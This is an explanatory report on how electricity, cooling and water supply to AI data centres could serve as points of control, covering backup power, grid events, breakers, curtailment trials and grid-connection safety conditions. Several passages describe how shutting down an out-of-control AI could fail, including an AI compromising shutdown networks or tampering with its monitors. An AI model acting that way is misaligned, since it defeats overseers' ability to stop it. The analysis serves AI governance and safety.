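# Power, cooling and water supply as points of control over AI systems

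## What do large AI systems need from power, cooling and water?

Companies develop and run large AI systems in data centres, buildings or campuses that house computers and their power, cooling and network equipment. A data centre draws electricity around the clock and turns nearly all of it into heat. Pumps, fans and refrigeration equipment must carry that heat outdoors as fast as the computers produce it, and many sites evaporate water to do so. The owner of the computers relies on others for much of this: an electric utility, a grid operator, often a water authority, and the public bodies that issue permits. This dependence raises the question of how far anyone could use power, cooling or water to influence AI.

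That question belongs to compute governance, the study of how computing power ("compute") can be used to steer AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic reasoning. Once data, algorithms or trained models are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Computing hardware is physical, and while one user occupies a chip's capacity, another cannot use it. The paper is mainly about the chips, which also need power and cooling for as long as they run.

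### From the grid to the chip

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual electrical path. Power arrives from the grid at medium voltage, above 1,000 volts of alternating current, and a transformer in the data centre's substation steps it down, typically to 480 volts in the United States and 400 volts in Europe and Asia. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that bridges short interruptions (diesel generators usually cover longer ones). A busway, a heavy conductor that distributes power through the building, carries it to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers.

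Each rack has its own fuses and circuit breakers. Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, and converters on the circuit boards then lower that to below 1 volt. The chips need hundreds to thousands of amperes at this low voltage, so the last converters have to sit beside the chips.

AI is straining this design because its racks need so much current. Current equals power divided by voltage, so at 48 volts a 100-kilowatt rack carries more than 2,000 amperes, and a one-megawatt rack would carry about 20,000. Large operators and equipment makers are therefore moving to around 800 volts of direct current within the rack, and Lee and colleagues expect the same change to spread to the busway and eventually the transformer. Grid power still comes in through a substation, whatever voltage the racks use.

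### From the chip to the outside air

For the return journey Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, suggests that readers "follow the heat" through three loops of fluid.

The first loop runs through the racks. Ordinary data centres cool their racks with air, but modern AI racks produce too much heat in too little space for that. Instead, a liquid, usually treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The warmed liquid then passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers its heat to the second loop, the one that serves the building. In many data centres, a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, cools the second loop and moves the heat into a third, which carries it outdoors.

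Water consumption depends mostly on how a data centre releases heat outdoors. A cooling tower sprays warm water down through rising air, and some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its coils and evaporates no water. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) describes some older designs, called adiabatic systems, that evaporate water into the incoming air to cool it before it reaches the computers.

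The phrase "closed-loop cooling", which means that the same liquid is recirculated, causes some confusion about water use. Masanet points out that a closed loop still needs water for its first filling, and the phrase may describe only the loop inside the building. A site can recirculate the liquid that cools its chips and still evaporate water from a rooftop tower.

Chips that can run hotter may make the cooling tower, and often the chiller, unnecessary. If the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, by Masanet's rule of thumb a dry cooler, which is a radiator with fans, can provide all the cooling in outside air of up to 40°C. Most climates stay below that most of the time, though a site needs a chiller for any hotter hours. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, already specifies 45°C liquid cooling for its Vera Rubin racks. A designer can therefore replace most of the water, sometimes by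 using more electricity, but has no comparable way to replace the electricity.

### How much power

An ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW) per rack. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in one NVIDIA NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, use more than 100 kW, enough for about 100 American homes. For the next generation, the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack, according to its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

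The largest AI sites can now draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI infrastructure, measures sites by IT load, which is the power that the computers need, excluding cooling and other overheads. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in operation as of November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction keeps to plan. The site figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may not use all of its capacity. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

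Cooling and other overheads add to the power that IT equipment draws. To estimate the total, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT load by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless evidence about a particular site supports a different factor. With a factor of 1.2, New Carlisle would need roughly 1,240 MW at its peak.

The same question of what to count explains why figures for a single chip disagree. NVIDIA's H100, which first shipped in 2022, still serves as the common unit of AI computing, and writers often put its power at anything from 1 to 1.3 kW. NVIDIA rates the chip alone at up to 700 watts. But nobody runs a chip alone. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, since the server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and it notes that these servers run at or near their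 peak when they do AI work. The rest is arithmetic:

| What the figure includes | Power per H100 |
|---|---|
| The chip alone | up to 0.7 kW |
| Its share of an eight-chip server | 1.275 kW |
| The same, with the cluster's network, storage and management equipment | about 1.4 kW |
| The same, with cooling and other site overheads | about 1.7 to 2.0 kW |

A round figure of 1 kW is too high for the chip alone and too low for its share of a fully loaded server, so it is probably a typical draw or a rough compromise. The choice of figure affects estimates of how many chips a site can power. An IT load of 100 MW supports about 70,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, but would seem to support twice as many at 0.7 kW.

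Newer chips also perform more operations per watt. Analysts therefore express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single AI data centre, measured this way, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Training and inference

AI systems use computing power in two phases, training and inference. In training, computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to produce a finished model. Inference is running that model, whether to answer a user's question or to carry out a task as an agent. One training run takes far more computation than one act of inference, but people use popular models so heavily that inference can take more in total. Sastry and colleagues judged in early 2024 that inference already took up most AI computing.

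Geography is the more important difference for anyone who wants to control the power supply. In a large training run, many thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. NVIDIA's design for H100 clusters limits cables of the main network type to 50 metres. Training across several distant sites is possible, but it adds points of failure. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two more years, because sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, but it said this was "far from clear".

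Inference does not have to happen in one place. Each copy of a model can run independently on a comparatively small group of chips, and the copies do not have to be near their users. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Operators can therefore spread inference over many smaller sites, wherever there is spare power.

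A cut at one campus could therefore halt a training run, while a model already in use might keep running at dozens of other sites, some in other countries. But serving a popular model to millions of people also takes a lot of capacity in total, much of it in large data centres, and a single site may train one model while running several others.

### What makes a supply a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supply or step that an activity needs, that few parties control, and that is hard to replace quickly. AI systems need electricity, and few parties control it locally, because a developer who wants a large grid connection at a given place usually has to deal with one utility or grid operator.

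The third condition is speed of replacement. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the corresponding work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years. It puts the wait from planning to connection at 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia and 2.5 in Dallas. Average delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. This condition is the most contestable because a growing number of developers shorten the wait by building a power plant on the site.

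Control over a chokepoint has four possible uses:

- **Seeing:** finding out where large AI sites are and how big they are.
- **Setting conditions:** granting a connection, a permit or a supply only to operators who accept certain obligations.
- **Slowing:** delaying new capacity or capping its growth.
- **Stopping:** cutting the supply to a running site, most obviously in an emergency.

Observing a data centre may take no more than meter readings, permit files and photographs. Stopping it takes a switch that works in time and someone with the legal authority to use it. Conditions and delays have the most force before a site opens, when its developer is losing money while waiting for power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in the United States. They found that a one-year delay would cost it about $550 million,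 or about 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost it about $441 million. The model rests mainly on public data and they call its conclusions tentative, but the larger loss from delay explains why they think governments that can shorten approval times have considerable room to bargain with developers.

### Electricity compared with AI chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Electricity shares the first three properties, with some qualifications, but its supply chain is not very concentrated.

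The detectability of AI chips is hard to separate from the power and cooling they need. Sastry and colleagues cite the large power consumption of AI clusters as one reason outsiders can find them. A crate of chips is easy to hide, but a hundred-megawatt site has a substation, usually rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment too large to fit indoors. Epoch AI looks for all of these in satellite images, though small sites are much harder to pick out.

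Excludability means a supplier can deny a good to a particular party. The owner of a chip can refuse one customer or one kind of job and keep serving the rest, but a utility can only refuse service to the whole site, so a disconnection affects everyone whose work runs there.

Electricity is among the easiest goods to quantify because utilities meter it for billing. Meters record only energy, however, and the amount of computing done with a given number of megawatts depends on the type of chip and how heavily it is used. Chips have published specifications, so an inspector who can count them can calculate their maximum performance directly.

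Electricity falls short on the fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. As of 2024, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could supply, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. A few governments have leverage over these companies, and the United States has used its leverage to restrict what Chinese buyers can obtain. But almost any country can generate electricity, from many fuels and with equipment from many makers, so no government could withhold it from AI developers worldwide.

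Few countries could power a large number of very large AI sites, although many could power a handful. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of Chinese, but half of French and 90% of British. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' count, about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025. This gives American utilities and regulators local leverage over much of the world's capacity, though nobody has leverage over all of it.

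Electricity has one advantage as a point of control that the four properties leave out. A chip needs electricity for as long as it runs, so whoever supplies the power can still act years after the chip is sold. A government that controls chip sales can act mainly at the moment of sale, since a chip normally keeps working once the buyer has it.

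## What happens when power, cooling or water is cut off?

Most data centres can keep all their computers running when they lose grid power, because operators install batteries and generators. If a utility opens a breaker at the substation, the site can usually run for hours or days. A complete loss of cooling stops the computers within minutes or even seconds, while a loss of water matters only at sites that evaporate it for cooling. The time available depends largely on what the site has stored, such as battery charge and diesel, cool liquid in the pipes, or water in a tank.

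### Losing the grid

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens first when a data centre loses grid power. An electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle (a full cycle of American grid power lasts about 17 milliseconds). The uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, starts feeding the computers from its battery so that they keep working, and a signal goes out to start the generators.

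The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes three common designs for backup power in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have central battery units of 2 to 5 MW each, and others put a 3 to 4 kW unit in each rack. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Batteries only need to last until the diesel generators are running, which normally takes well under a minute, but they typically hold several minutes' charge in case a generator is slow to start.

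After that, the limit is fuel. Tanks on site commonly hold enough for a day or two, and a site can run for longer if tankers keep arriving. Supplying enough fuel is harder at the largest AI sites. A big diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a site drawing 100 MW would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, a little less than one road tanker carries. New Carlisle, at the 1,240 MW estimated above, would need about ten tankers an hour if it had generators for its whole load. Stopping fuel deliveries would therefore affect a very large site much sooner than an ordinary one.

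A site need not have that much backup. An operator may decide that generators are not worth the cost for a training run, which can resume from a saved copy of the model called a checkpoint. Those computers would then stop when grid power did. But some AI developers are buying backup on a large scale. Epoch AI found 238 diesel emergency generators in the plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic. It also notes that American facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and that generators at a gigawatt-scale site might reach that total in a few hours. These requirements give operators a reason to avoid routine use of diesel, but they would not physically stop a generator from running during an outage.

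### The Virginia events

On July 10, 2024, data centres left the grid on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that diverts electrical surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC counted six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

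About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres, left the grid when the data centres' own protective equipment moved them to backup power. The utility disconnected none of it. Much of that equipment counts voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off together and did not return for hours.

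A similar event followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, puts the drop in demand at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying it was 1,800 MW. The largest event came on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to move to backup. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures, out of a total demand of nearly 100,000 MW.

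The data centres started these transfers themselves, but a utility that disconnected a site would trigger the same equipment. The events are therefore the nearest thing to a large trial of cutting the grid supply, and neither NERC nor PJM reports that computing stopped. Their reviews were about the grid, so they do not prove that every server stayed on, and a few hours on backup power is weak evidence of what would happen in a cut lasting several days. Still, the events suggest that cutting the grid supply would not stop an AI system quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events of this kind and lists backup power as one of five reasons an American order to cut an AI system's electricity could fail.

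The US government has begun to rely on data centres to keep running without the grid. In October 2026 the Department of Energy issued an emergency order to prevent blackouts in PJM's region, where many power plants were down for maintenance during unusually warm weather. According to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026), the order allowed PJM to direct data centres to switch to their backup generators if necessary, which would take their demand off the grid while keeping their computers on. The department counted 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation nationwide.

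### Switching off inside the site

To stop the computers at once, someone has to cut the power downstream of the UPS batteries. Opening a breaker upstream of the UPS only starts the backup sequence. Opening one on the UPS output, on the busway or in the rack cuts power to the computers immediately, unless the racks have their own batteries.

Many computer rooms have a single emergency power-off control, usually a covered red button near an exit. It disconnects the room's computers from both the grid and the batteries, and normally shuts down the room's own cooling equipment. The button is there to protect people, such as firefighters who need to know that the equipment around them has no power, or someone trying to free a colleague who is touching a live conductor. The US National Electrical Code requires it only where the designer uses a set of relaxed wiring rules for computer rooms. Some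 operators prefer to leave it out, because an accidental press shuts down everything in the room. A large AI campus has many such rooms, and each button affects only its own room.

Staff with more time can shut a hall down in an orderly way by saving the running jobs, switching off the servers, preventing the generators from starting and then opening the breakers. In an emergency they can open the breakers immediately, but this loses any work done since the last checkpoint.

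Keeping the computers off takes a further step, because operators often set servers to restart when power returns so that a site can recover from an outage with nobody present. The software that assigns jobs may then resume them from their checkpoints. An emergency power-off prevents this because it stays tripped until someone resets it and closes the breakers. Maintenance crews also prevent it by padlocking a breaker open and attaching a tag that names the person who holds the key, a practice known as lockout. An official who kept the key could keep a data hall off for as long as necessary, provided that nobody on site cut the lock.

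Operators can open many modern breakers remotely, which is quicker than sending someone but relies on a computer network. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system out of human control might compromise the IT systems that would carry a shutdown order. A manual breaker avoids that weakness, but someone has to be there to open it.

Their report ranks the possible responses to such a system on six levels, from monitoring at the lowest to disconnection from the grid at the highest. Shutdown by the data-centre operator is the fourth level, and it could fail if the operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised". Utilities and governments appear only at higher levels. The company that runs the building therefore controls the fastest means of shutdown, and an outsider needs either its cooperation or a way in.

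### Turning the power down

Curtailment, an ordered or contracted reduction in power use, can be partial. Utilities have long paid factories to use less power when demand peaks, and recent tests show that AI clusters can do the same. Most of the evidence comes from Emerald AI, a company that sells software for doing this.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in a commercial data centre run by Oracle. On May 1 and again on May 3, 2025, two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power use by 25%, hold the cut for three hours and make each change over 15 minutes. Afterwards, power use had to stay below its level before the cut, so that delayed work would not cause a new peak.

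The software sorted jobs by how much slowing their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest class could not slow down at all, while the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. To save power, the software could pause a job, run it on fewer chips, or cap the power of each chip, which lowers the chip's voltage and clock speed. Training jobs saved a checkpoint before they were paused or moved, so they lost little work. The cluster met the utilities' targets on both days. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the team reports that the software missed no power target and slowed no job beyond its limit.

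These results call for some caution. Ten of the fifteen authors worked for Emerald AI, and another for NVIDIA. The team had measured in advance how each job would respond to less power, which may be harder for an operator with thousands of customers. The cluster was also tiny. At 400 watts per chip, its processors draw at most about 100 kW, around one ten-thousandth of the load at New Carlisle.

A later test removed one of these advantages by not telling the control software when jobs would start or finish. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day test of a 130 kW cluster of newer chips in London. National Grid, the company that runs Britain's main transmission lines, and an American research institute sent the cluster 22 requests, some with no warning. In a replay of a 2019 emergency, when lightning led to a sudden loss of generation,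 the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other runs it cut power use by 40% in about a minute, or held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met every target, though this was again the vendor's own test on a small cluster.

A partial power cut is technically easy, at least at this scale, but it is a weak way to restrain a particular AI system because the operator decides which jobs to slow. In London, high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed through a ten-hour reduction because the software took power from less important work. If an authority ordered a 40% cut at a site with a worrying training run, the operator could protect that run and slow everything else. The authority would have to specify which job to slow as well as how much power to cut, and then find some way to check that the operator had complied.

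Computing also falls by a smaller percentage than power does. In Phoenix, lowering the chips' power limits reduced speed only modestly at first, and more steeply as the limits tightened. Work can move elsewhere, too. During a winter peak in Virginia, Williams and colleagues sent 10% of a cluster's live inference traffic to another cluster in Illinois, which reduced the load on Virginia's grid while users still got their answers.

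### Losing the cooling

Without cooling, the computers' own heat builds up. The liquid in the racks warms first, and the chips warm with it. When a chip reaches a set temperature, it slows down to give off less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip or its server switches off automatically.

A simple formula gives the time available after a complete loss of cooling:

*t* = *m c* Δ*T* / *P*

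Here *m* is the mass of the coolant and *c* is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree (about 4.19 kilojoules for water). Δ*T* is the margin, or how many degrees the coolant can warm before the equipment has to stop, and *P* is the rate at which the computers produce heat.

For example, if a rack produces 100 kW of heat and the 50 kg of water circulating through it can safely warm by 20 degrees, the water can absorb 50 × 4.19 × 20, or 4,190 kilojoules. At 100 kilojoules per second, it reaches that limit in about 42 seconds. If a hall produces 1 MW and shares 10 cubic metres of water (10,000 kg) that can safely warm by 10 degrees, the same calculation gives 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

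Both figures are rough. The metal in the pipes and servers absorbs some heat and adds time, while coolant mixed with glycol holds less heat than pure water and takes some away. The larger assumption is that the pumps keep running, so that all the water shares the heat. If they stop, each chip can warm only what is directly on top of it. A one-kilowatt chip under a plate with half a kilogram of copper and 100 grams of water would use up a 20-degree margin in about 12 seconds. (The masses are again only illustrative.)

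The formula also shows how an operator can gain time. Slowing the chips until they produce half as much heat doubles the time. A large tank of chilled water adds time by increasing *m*. If part of the cooling still works, *P* is only the heat it fails to remove, so a hall that has lost a tenth of its cooling warms about a tenth as fast as one that has lost it all.

A grid failure can turn into a cooling failure if the backup does not cover the pumps and chillers. Batteries often power only the computers, so the chillers have to wait for the generators and then take several minutes to restart. Operators of dense AI halls therefore have good reason to put the pumps on batteries too. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre, describe a cooling failure in which a component in one UPS burned out and all the chillers and water pumps stopped, although the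 laboratory had three sets of them. The hall overheated, and staff began shutting down computers by hand to reduce the heat. They restarted the machines once power and cooling were back, but when the slides were written, nobody knew why all three sets had failed together.

The best-known recent case took much longer to develop. CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from CyrusOne's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. In November 2025, staff and contractors there failed to follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to CyrusOne's statement in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded. CME says that the first repair attempts made things worse and that several chillers eventually failed.

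Press reports allow a rough timeline, given here in US Eastern time:

- **November 27, 5:19 a.m.:** CyrusOne first told clients of a problem, according to a confidential analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025).
- **November 27, 9:41 p.m.:** CME notified its clients of "technical issues", as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, report.
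- **November 28, 8:30 a.m.:** Trading in stock futures and options fully reopened, and other markets followed gradually, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*.

More than 16 hours passed between the first warning and the notice to CME's clients, and almost 11 more before the reopening. The site never lost power. CME had a backup data centre near New York but decided against moving there because it expected a short outage based on the information it had. Spare chillers might not have helped either. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* points out that chillers that share controls, pipes, power feeds or operating procedures can all fail for the same reason.

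Aurora is an exchange's data centre, so its timings do not apply directly to racks of AI chips, which would overheat faster after a total cooling failure. But the case shows how unpredictable a cooling failure can be, even for the people in charge of the equipment, so cutting off cooling is a poor way to shut computers down. The pumps and chillers are inside the site, and anyone who can reach them can probably also reach the breakers, which stop the computers without overheating them first.

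### Losing the water

Water usually arrives through a main that a public utility can close without entering the site. Whether a shutoff disrupts operations depends on how the site releases its heat outdoors.

A cooling tower needs a steady supply of water, called make-up water, to replace what evaporates and what operators drain to stop minerals from building up. Many operators keep a reserve in tanks, and its size determines how long a site can continue after the supply is cut off. Each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that gets rid of 100 MW entirely by evaporation loses about 150 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, a reserve the size of an Olympic swimming pool (2,500 cubic metres) would last about 17 hours, or somewhat less allowing for the water that operators drain.

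Tankers help less with water than with diesel, because a 100 MW site in these illustrations would need about five loads of water an hour but less than one of fuel. A site with its own well could continue for longer. Otherwise, the cooling towers stop working when the tanks run dry and the site has a cooling failure, but its staff have hours of warning. They can save their work, reduce the load to what the remaining equipment can cool, or shut the computers down in an orderly way.

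If the water main is cut off, a site with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers might run unaffected for weeks or months. The same liquid keeps circulating, and staff only have to replace what escapes through leaks and maintenance. An adiabatic system, which wets the incoming air, may not need water on a cool day, but on a hot one the site might have to reduce its load. A site described as "closed-loop" still needs the main if it has an evaporative tower outdoors.

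The table below compares the three supplies. Power has two rows because the result depends heavily on where the cut occurs. The entries for water are based on the calculations above rather than on a recorded outage.

| What someone cuts | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Risk of equipment damage | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | Hours to days with full backup; immediate or within minutes without it | Whole site | Easy, though some sites must reconnect by hand | Low while backup works | Utility or grid operator |
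| Power inside the site | Immediate | A rack, a hall or the whole site | Hours, with staff present; unsaved work is lost | Low to moderate after an abrupt cut | Data-centre operator |
| Cooling | Seconds to minutes after total loss; hours after partial loss | Usually a hall or building | Hours or longer if chillers fail | Highest of the four, if automatic shutdown fails | Data-centre operator |
| Water | Hours to days at evaporative sites; little effect elsewhere | Whole site | Easy once supply returns | Low if staff reduce the load in time | Water utility, or the operator if it has a well |

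## Can a grid connection or building permit carry safety conditions?

A site with full backup power can keep running through a cut in its grid supply, but a new site needs a series of approvals before it opens, and each can carry conditions. Governments already use these approvals to make developers pay for power lines, limit noise or save water. In principle, they could also ask which AI systems a site will run and how its operator will keep them under control.

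### How a large site gets connected

The details vary between countries and utilities, but the steps are broadly similar. Developers usually apply for permits while the grid work is under way.

| Step | What happens | Where someone can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer asks the utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date, usually with a deposit. | The utility can reject an incomplete request or demand proof that the developer controls the land. |
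| Grid study | Engineers model whether existing lines and power plants can carry the load, and what happens if it suddenly disappears. | The operator sets the order of the studies and can ask for more data. |
| Capacity allocation | The operator offers some or all of the power, perhaps in stages. | It can ration capacity or offer only interruptible service. |
| Agreement and upgrades | The parties sign a contract, and the utility builds lines and substations. | The regulator can set standard terms for payment, disclosure and curtailment. |
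| Permits | Local and state authorities review land use, construction, water and emissions. | Each authority can refuse, or approve with conditions, and opponents can sue. |
| Energisation | Inspectors and engineers test the connection, and the utility switches it on. | The utility can wait until every test and approval is complete. |

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, state commissions regulate the supply to customers, and local governments control most land use. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for large loads, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts,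 regardless of what it uses the power for.

Applications are a poor guide to what developers will build, because many are speculative or duplicates. In August 2026 the queue in Texas held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state grid's record demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. In September the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that grid, conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and left 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts out of its first group study. A grid operator with a queue like this has its own reasons to scrutinize applicants.

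The connection agreement is the best place for a lasting condition because the contract still applies after the site opens. In November 2026 staff at the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed a standard agreement for large loads, under a state law that also covers curtailment in grid emergencies. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection facilities, disclose data on its energy and water use, and accept audits by ERCOT and the commission's staff. ERCOT could reassign the customer's capacity in specified circumstances. A safety condition could use the same disclosure, audit and reassignment terms but require information about safety.

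### The argument for safety conditions

Supporters of safety conditions argue that unless someone tells officials which sites train or run the most capable ("frontier") models, who uses those models and how to interrupt them, officials may have to find out during an emergency. Developers request a grid connection years earlier, when they need officials' approval.

Applicants would have to name the site's owner, its operator and its main computing customers. They would state whether the site is for frontier training, frontier inference, ordinary cloud computing or military work, and who could use it from abroad. They would also describe their security standards, their records of who uses the computers, their shutdown procedures, and any backup power that would keep the site running if its grid supply were cut. Asking what the computers are for has a precedent in Québec, where the public utility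 already treats cryptocurrency mining as a separate category of use.

Somebody would have to check the answers. Independent auditors could review a site's security, its checks on customers and its incident records, and test whether the shutdown procedure works. Many utilities already refuse to energise a new building until an electrical or fire inspector has approved it, without inspecting it themselves. In the same way, a utility could rely on a certificate from an AI or cybersecurity authority that had examined the data centre, so grid engineers would not have to judge a model.

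Sites would get better service in return for complying. A compliant site might move up the queue, receive more capacity, pay a lower tariff or get a right to expand later, while other sites would wait longer or accept power that the operator may interrupt. Developers would probably accept a lot of paperwork for a faster connection, given the high cost of delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate.

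Some duties would continue after the site opened, because it can become riskier without looking any different from outside. The operator might have to report new chips, a new class of model or a change of major customer. An operator that signs a curtailment agreement, promising to reduce its power use on request, also has to work out which jobs can wait. Authorities could ask it to record what those jobs are and whether hospitals, banks or emergency services depend on them. The authorities would then know more about what the site is used for, even if nobody ever ordered a reduction.

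These measures are meant to add a layer of protection whose failures are only partly correlated with those of other layers. Safety tests can miss a dangerous capability, a company under competitive pressure can ignore its own rules, and a capable AI system might tamper with the software that monitors it. Physical controls fail for other reasons, such as when a company uses private generators or sites abroad. Suppose that software controls and power controls each fail in one emergency out of ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one emergency out of a hundred. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, both fail together in one out of ten, and the extra layer adds no protection.

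The answer probably lies between these cases and may depend more on politics than on engineering. A government that gives way to industry over model testing is likely to give way over grid connections too. But an AI system that has escaped its software controls would still need electricity, fuel deliveries and the cooperation of people on site, and securing all of these might delay it long enough for someone to notice. This holds only while dangerous systems need large, identifiable sites.

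Supporters also concede that operators could describe frontier work as ordinary cloud computing, that lobbyists could weaken the rules until they achieve little, and that a government could use lists of AI customers for surveillance or to punish opponents. The proposal outlines what to investigate, and nobody has tried it yet.

### Would grid bodies enforce them?

Grid regulators have a narrow mandate. FERC's work on large loads centres on consumer protection, reliability, transparency and non-discriminatory access to transmission, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation* (2026). FERC may reject even a condition that concerns the grid itself. PJM wanted to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation, but in October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction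 and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). A rule that gave one data centre worse service than another because of the models it runs would face the same objections, and could not be justified on reliability grounds.

States have more power to set safety conditions than local governments do, and their legislatures can widen a commission's mandate. Local planning powers concern the use of land, so a council can justify a noise limit much more easily than a rule about model testing. Developers already challenge these powers in court. Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

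Grid bodies also lack the expertise to judge safety, though the proposal avoids much of this problem by leaving that judgement to another authority. That authority would need legal standing and enough staff to keep up with the queue of applications, or waiting for its certificate would add to the delays.

A harder problem is that the applicant may not know the answers. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026), which uses satellite images of American sites, lists three very large buildings on which construction began in October 2026. Nscale is developing one for Anthropic, Related Digital another for Oracle and OpenAI, and Crusoe the third for Microsoft. A developer can name its tenant but can hardly predict what the tenant, or the tenant's customers, will train there in three years. The customer may also assign the agreement to someone else. The Texas commission's staff have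 asked whether their standard contract should prohibit this, and the answer would matter a great deal for a safety condition.

Grid bodies also have little reason to care about model risk, except when an AI system threatens the grid. The operator has to respond within seconds when 1,500 MW of data centres drop off the Virginia grid, but it is no more responsible for a computer virus that someone writes with a model's help than for a fraud that someone commits in an office it supplies. Utilities earn money from large customers and compete to attract them, so a utility with strict safety terms might lose a project to another utility. The terms would have to come from a government whose rules cover both utilities.

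### Conditions that governments have set

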